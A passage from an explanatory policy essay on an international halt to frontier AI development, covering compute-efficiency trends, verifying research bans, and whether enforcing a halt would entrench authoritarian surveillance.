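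| 60-fold (MIRI, highest) | 1.1 years | 5 months | 1.5 years |

None of these rates is well established. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. It describes the method as "quite unreliable". Some developers also tailor models to the tests researchers use to measure ability, which makes progress look faster than it is.

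Small clusters may benefit less than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains to two changes that help large models far more than small ones. An earlier estimate put a decade of progress at 22,000-fold, but the gain may have been only 20-fold for very small models trained with 10^16 operations. The training runs that matter under the treaty are much larger than these, though still far smaller than frontier runs.

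On the other hand, a secret project could use *distillation*, a shortcut that independent inventors don't have, to train a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability using 3 percent of its training compute. MIRI's high figures measure how little compute developers need to match an ability that someone else has already reached. A secret project would start in that position because it could still imitate the existing models.

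A halt of two or three years could therefore rely mainly on controlling chips, unless the highest estimates are right, but a halt lasting decades could not.

### Why the treaty would restrict research

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last for decades if necessary, so they would restrict research as well as chips. If threefold yearly progress slowed to a tenth of its pace, the 4.2 years would become 42. They also worry that another invention like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could come without warning. The transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. A completely different approach to AI might not need many specialized chips.

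The treaty would ban or monitor research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, lets people train it across many small sites, or leads to better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 ways to check or support such a ban. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best defenses against secret projects, and governments already know how to use both. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Known AI companies could have resident auditors, as American nuclear plants have had since 1978, and software could screen their code for forbidden work. Interviewing the most important researchers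 also looks feasible, since leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, though tens of millions of people may have basic AI skills.

A small group with a few chips would be much harder to catch. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop. That is half of what the treaty would let anyone own unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger tests. If they ran those tests at a monitored site, inspectors could notice a method that was not on the approved list.

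A secret project today needs skilled people, any of whom might reveal it. Automated research would remove much of this protection, because a project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore regards secret data centers as the hardest problem for a research ban.

He guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. That might make a long halt possible, but he calls the figure speculative. Progress could also fall by less than research does.

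Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". One objection is that permitted and prohibited research can't be cleanly separated, because a technique that improves a medical model may also improve a general one. Cautious officials would therefore probably forbid too much, as they did with tuberculosis research. The treaty also forbids teaching and publishing prohibited research, so it would restrict universities as well as companies.

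Free speech is another obstacle. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print the principles of the hydrogen bomb. AI researchers have published far more of their methods than bomb designers did, so there is less left to keep secret.

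Scher and colleagues also cite American export controls on encryption, which the government relaxed in 1996, as a precedent. The precedent is discouraging, because a programmer released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991 and it soon spread around the world despite the controls.

Large companies do most of the work at the frontier and would probably obey a research ban, so these objections don't show that it would fail. But some research would continue, so any chips that escaped control would become more dangerous each year, as Carlsmith points out. Checking a research ban also means watching people, not only machines, and a repressive government could abuse that surveillance.

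### Models that are already public

No government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had released many of them for anyone to copy. The treaty would ban further training of these models beyond 10^23 operations. The chip rule would do little to enforce that limit, because sixteen unmonitored H100s could reach it in about six months, or in 73 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

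A halt is meant to prevent more capable models, so it can still serve its purpose when existing models are public. But public models make cheating easier, since a secret project could imitate them or use them to help with research. The more capable they are when the halt begins, the more they would help. A public model that could do frontier AI research largely by itself would undermine the halt, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one and inspectors could not watch every small cluster. Governments that want to keep a halt possible therefore have a reason to stop companies from releasing such a model, even if they are not ready to stop training.

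### Chips, uranium and software

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already makes similar checks on nuclear material. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has moved or opened something. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry of AI chips to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium.

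Chips are in some respects easier to monitor than uranium. Many countries have uranium in the ground, but in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometers. Each chip can carry its own serial number. A large AI data center needs as much electricity as a small city for as long as it runs, while a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium can be fairly compact and use little power.

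Software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough that it cannot rule out a bomb. That amount depends on physics and barely changes, while the number of chips needed for a given AI model falls every year. Inspectors can also detect traces of nuclear material by wiping surfaces with a cloth. They can discover a theft by comparing the remaining material with the records, but this doesn't work for a copied model because the original is still there.

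The United States and China have not settled which checks they would accept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by a group that included Chinese and Western researchers, examined what the two countries could learn from past cooperation and where the limits of verification lay. Speed may be one of those limits. Under the draft treaty, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the Executive Council. A run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 H100s about 12 days, so an inspection could interrupt it, but only if someone already knew the site's location.

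## Would enforcing a halt entrench authoritarian power?

Few people would notice inspectors in a data center. They would notice officials checking what they ran on their own computers, and a very long halt might come to that. Several opponents of a halt therefore fear that enforcing one would create a tyranny that nobody could remove. Set out in steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. A lasting halt must cover the whole world, because any country left out could develop AI alone.
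2. As AI becomes cheaper to build, enforcers must watch smaller and smaller groups.
3. That takes intrusive surveillance, and enough force to overcome any country that resists.
4. Governments keep such powers after the original reason for them has gone.
5. So a lasting halt risks a permanent, worldwide tyranny.

### Who makes the argument

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) gives the fullest version of the argument. (He is not the Barnett who proposed the "Off Switch".) He starts from an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which suggests that people could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10^24 operations. That much computing cost roughly $1 million in 2023, and the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised the cost of making chips by 1,000 percent, or elevenfold, about three and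 a half halvings would cancel the increase, which would take 7 to 10 years.

Better training methods would lower the cost further. Researchers often find them in small experiments and share them in papers, so stopping this work would mean policing "what is ordinarily considered free speech". He concludes, with some uncertainty, that only a global police state could keep a halt going for more than a few decades. He would accept even that if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence was strong enough.

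In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) argues that enforcing a ban would require a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of "permanent tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe". She refers readers to Matthew Barnett for the details.

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, puts the argument in religious terms. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), he said that stopping AI would require someone to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", and he compared a world state to "East Germany with no escape". In his theory, the Antichrist, the final world dictator of Christian prophecy, would gain power by constantly warning of Armageddon and promising peace and safety. Thiel thinks Armageddon and a world state are both real dangers, but that people should worry much more about the world state because nobody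 else does. That lack of attention is a good reason to study the risk of a world state, but it doesn't make one more likely.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, points out that Thiel's villain closely resembles the people who want to regulate his investments, which include a surveillance company. That is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument, just as Edison's stake in direct current didn't make him wrong about the deaths from high-voltage wires.

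In a 2008 book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more (quoted by Caplan on Econlib, 2008). He wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over this risk, but he warned people who want the world to unite against other threats that "unification itself" might be the greater threat.

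Caplan noted on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China loosened its controls after Mao. A world state might last longer, because its subjects would have no freer country to flee to or compare with their own.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Thiel was partly answering Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

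Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, but in Bostrom's example anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but some of the students it sent home would guess the reason. After a few cities had been destroyed, officials might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, since the alternative is civil war with nuclear weapons.

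The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, as Bostrom defines it, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people have varied motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. If one person in a million is like that, there are about 8,000 of them. Bostrom defines devastation as at least the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

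If civilization is vulnerable to devastation by a new technology, the general remedies are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates such policing by imagining that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

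Bostrom acknowledges that despots could use such a system to prevent rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could force its views on everyone. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow people to try an alternative. Even an unused system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for a later ruler to switch on. But such a system takes years to build, and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. A careful system built in calm times might also prevent a harsher one from being built in a panic. Bostrom says he is not giving an overall verdict, though Thiel treats him as a supporter of world government.

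His reasoning gives less support to policing AI research than either side might assume. It favors the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as destroying a city, but many people approve of AI research. Frontier AI also still takes thousands of specialized chips, which makes it more like a real nuclear weapon than one that is easy to build. The freedom tag becomes relevant only if anyone can build dangerous AI with ordinary equipment.

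### Does a worldwide halt need a world government?

A long halt would have to cover nearly every country, but countries can follow worldwide rules without a world government. Members of the Montreal Protocol, for example, banned CFCs through their own laws.

Matthew Barnett doubts that this would work for AI. He compares a country that defies a halt to a tax haven. Governments have tried repeatedly to close tax havens and failed, because a small country can gain a great deal by being one. It could gain far more from advanced AI. But governments have never tried as hard to close tax havens as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would try to stop superintelligence. The treaty's members could cut off a country's chips and, as a last resort, bomb its data centers.

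That treaty would concentrate power, though it would not create a world state. Under its proposals, inspectors might fit AI chips with a mechanism that lets the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, switch them off remotely. The coalition would also control sales to outsiders of all advanced chips, including those not made for AI. Mutual distrust limits what the two governments could do together, but a small country that offended both would have little protection. Military and intelligence data centers might also face less intrusive inspections than commercial ones, so governments would keep more privacy than companies.

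If countries want AI so much that only overwhelming force could stop them, they will probably refuse to create that force, and the halt will collapse before it becomes a permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett accepts that his objection from tyranny may show only that a long halt is infeasible. But even a failed halt could leave its surveillance systems in place.

### Would enforcers have to watch ordinary people?

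Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks ordinary regulation can stall a technology for decades. His example in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) is nuclear power in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, founded in 1975, kept tightening its rules until new plants cost too much to be worth building. In 1973 the government had expected nuclear power to supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s. Someone told in 1978 that the country would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian police state. But the economy kept growing, and the government did not have to spy on physicists' homes to stop construction.

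The dates make the stall look more complete than it was. Heninger explains in a footnote that they run from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another. In 2016, builders finished a reactor they had begun in 1973, and in 2013 they began the one completed in 2023. The rules weren't the only cause of the stall, since demand for electricity grew more slowly than power companies had expected.

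The larger difficulty is that France, China and other countries kept building reactors. The case shows that one democracy can stall an industry without becoming a police state, but a lasting AI halt would have to stop the industry everywhere. Heninger answers that innovation depends on a few clusters of skilled people, which rarely move abroad when regulation crushes them. Countries that still build reactors use types developed before 1970. He admits that AI researchers can work remotely and that software is easy to copy. He also notes that most of his evidence concerns halts of about 50 years and gives little support for one of 1,000 years.

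Scher and colleagues reply more directly that inspectors can watch large data centers without watching citizens. The inspectors would also track the people able to do frontier research, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Even 50,000 people would be only about one in 160,000 of the world's population, whereas a freedom tag scheme would cover everyone. The intrusion could still be serious for those researchers.

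This reply weakens as costs fall. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually unless progress slows. They aren't sure anyone could monitor those computers, and they consider doing so morally undesirable. They would therefore restrict research now to avoid a later choice between watching everyone's computer and ending the halt. Heninger expects a long pause to slow progress dramatically as money and talent move to other industries, but nobody has tried one.

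The fear of a global police state is therefore a weak objection to a halt of two or three years, which could rely mainly on controlling chips, but a much stronger objection to a halt of several decades. Governments might also adopt intrusive surveillance when milder methods would be enough, because cameras and AI have made surveillance far cheaper than it was in 1978.

### Two enforcement powers that grew

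The United States has kept nuclear secrets since the 1940s and enforced drug laws for longer. In both cases officials gained powers that lasted for generations and used some of those powers for purposes largely unrelated to the original danger.

American nuclear secrecy law dates from 1946. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the atomic program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff to keep secret any documents about human experiments that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. A New Mexico newspaper identified several of the patients in 1993. In 1954 the commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs and later opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The government annulled that decision in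 2022, 55 years after his death.

Howard Morland, who wrote the 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*, argued in a passage Bostrom quotes that secrecy let "the nuclear establishment" carry on with "business as usual". But the secrecy law has loosened in some ways. Congress opened reactor technology to private companies in 1954, and officials have since released many old secrets. The law is still in force after 80 years, and it has not made the United States a dictatorship.

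Enforcing a ban can expand police powers when people can make and hide the banned item almost anywhere, as drug prohibition did in the United States. The Harrison Act of 1914 mainly required people who sold opium and cocaine products to register, keep records and pay a tax. In 1970 Congress let federal drug agents enter homes without knocking. It repealed that law four years later, after agents had raided innocent people, but other laws and court rulings allowed the practice to continue. From 1984, police forces could keep much of the property they seized in joint federal cases, which gave them a financial reason to seize more. From 1992 to 2013, the Drug Enforcement Administration collected records of nearly all calls from the United States to more than 100 countries, mostly from people it did not suspect of anything. The number of Americans in prison or jail for drug offenses rose from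 about 41,000 in 1980 to about 431,000 in 2019, and illegal drugs remained easy to buy.

American voters and courts have reversed some of this, and about half the states now allow adults to buy cannabis. The same kind of prohibition can be far more brutal under a ruler who faces few limits. In the Philippines, police killed more than 6,000 people in anti-drug operations under President Rodrigo Duterte, by the government's own count.

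AI enforcement would at first be more like control of nuclear material, with inspectors at a limited number of known sites. If costs fell far enough, it would become more like drug enforcement, with police looking for small amounts of equipment in private hands. The drug laws also suggest that governments would keep trying long after it was clear they could not succeed.

Matthew Barnett uses East Germany to argue that the harm can outlast the regime. Decades after reunification, people there were still more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians. But this is evidence of lasting political attitudes, not lasting surveillance. East Germans shut down the secret police in 1990, and from 1992 people could read the files it had kept on them. It helped that they could join a democratic country next door, which the subjects of a world tyranny could not do.

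### Continuing can concentrate power too

Scher and colleagues think the world faces a greater risk of authoritarian rule without a halt. A private company, perhaps working with a government, would probably build the first superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if it did what its owners wanted, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. That number is a guess, but the reasoning is plausible. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a population of 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 citizens. AI that could read every message and operate weapons would let a ruler manage with far fewer people.

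Bostrom's freedom tag also depends on AI to interpret the recordings, so advances in AI would make the surveillance state that Thiel fears easier to run. Thiel argues in the Hoover Institution interview that giving up dangerous technologies would be even more dangerous. Without economic growth, he expects people to fight over a fixed amount of wealth and politics to become more authoritarian. That is a better argument against stopping all technology than against stopping frontier AI, because other industries could keep growing, as they did when American nuclear power stalled.

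Even people who favor restraint worry about who would control it. Carlsmith fears that many kinds of international restraint would concentrate power and centralize AI development, especially if they included a way to approve new systems. Restraint could also give authoritarian governments an advantage over the countries that held back. Belrose adds that a sudden jump in ability after a pause could give one or a few AIs immense power.

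| Path | Who gains power | How they could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt of a few years | Governments that control data centers | Shutting down companies or countries they dislike |
| Halt of several decades | Police and intelligence agencies | Watching researchers, and perhaps home computers |
| Restart under one international project | The officials who run it | Using the most advanced AI without a rival to check them |
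| Continued race | Leading AI companies and their governments | Ruling without needing other people's cooperation |

A rough calculation shows how much a halt could raise the risk of permanent tyranny and still be worthwhile. Suppose that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, and that a 20-year halt would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20 percent to 10 percent. The halt would be worthwhile if it added less than about half a percentage point a year to the risk of tyranny. If continuing also carried a 5 percent risk of permanent tyranny that the halt would remove, the limit would rise to about three-quarters of a point a year.

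Caplan's estimate of 5 percent over a thousand years averages 0.005 percent a year, a hundredth of the lower limit. However, he was not estimating the risk in a world that enforced a halt, where it could be much higher. On these numbers, someone who takes the danger from AI seriously should not reject a halt merely because it creates some risk of tyranny. But a person who thinks a halt would reduce the danger by only one percentage point could reasonably reject it, because the limit would then be about 0.05 percentage points a year.

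### Limits on the enforcers

Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, control by several countries and openness about how officials use their authority. They offer no evidence that these safeguards would work. Governments have tried all of them elsewhere, along with expiry dates and courts, with mixed results.

A narrow mandate can stay narrow for decades. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for more than 60 years without gaining the power to arrest people or search their homes at will, partly because its task concerns particular materials. A mandate with a broad purpose is easier to stretch. A British surveillance law of 2000 let local councils watch people covertly to prevent or detect crime, and in 2008 the council in Poole secretly followed a family for three weeks to check whether they lived in the right area for a school. A tribunal ruled this unlawful in 2010. The draft AI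 treaty would limit chips by number, which is fairly clear, but it would let its technical body change the definition of restricted research. Requiring member countries' legislatures to approve any wider definition would make the mandate harder to stretch.

Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a power, though they often renew it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two, one of which officials used to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let that power lapse in 2020. Under an AI halt, surveillance powers could have their own expiry dates, separate from the limit on training, so that legislators could end one without ending the other.

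Courts work better when the people affected can take part. The secret American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. The court was less lenient than this suggests, because officials sometimes changed or withdrew a request when judges objected. But it usually heard only the government's side, and it repeatedly approved the phone records program. After Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the program, the American Civil Liberties Union sued, and an ordinary appeals court ruled it illegal in 2015. AI researchers accused of forbidden work would need a similar chance to see the evidence and challenge it in open court.

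Bostrom describes a technical form of shared control called structured transparency. Several independent bodies would have to give permission before a surveillance system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building such a system, but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice. International inspection had some success in the 1990s, when United Nations inspectors found and destroyed many of Iraq's weapons. But American intelligence agencies also used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, and press reports of the spying in 1999 helped discredit the inspections.

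The vetoes in the draft AI treaty would protect the United States and China from each other. They would do little to protect a Chinese dissident or an American researcher whose own government misused its new powers, since the other government would have no strong reason to object. Independent judges, or council seats for countries without frontier AI companies, might help more.

Leaks and reporters exposed the phone records program and the spying in Iraq when official checks had not. Scher and colleagues already want to protect whistleblowers who report secret AI projects. The same protection could cover people who report abuses by the inspectors.
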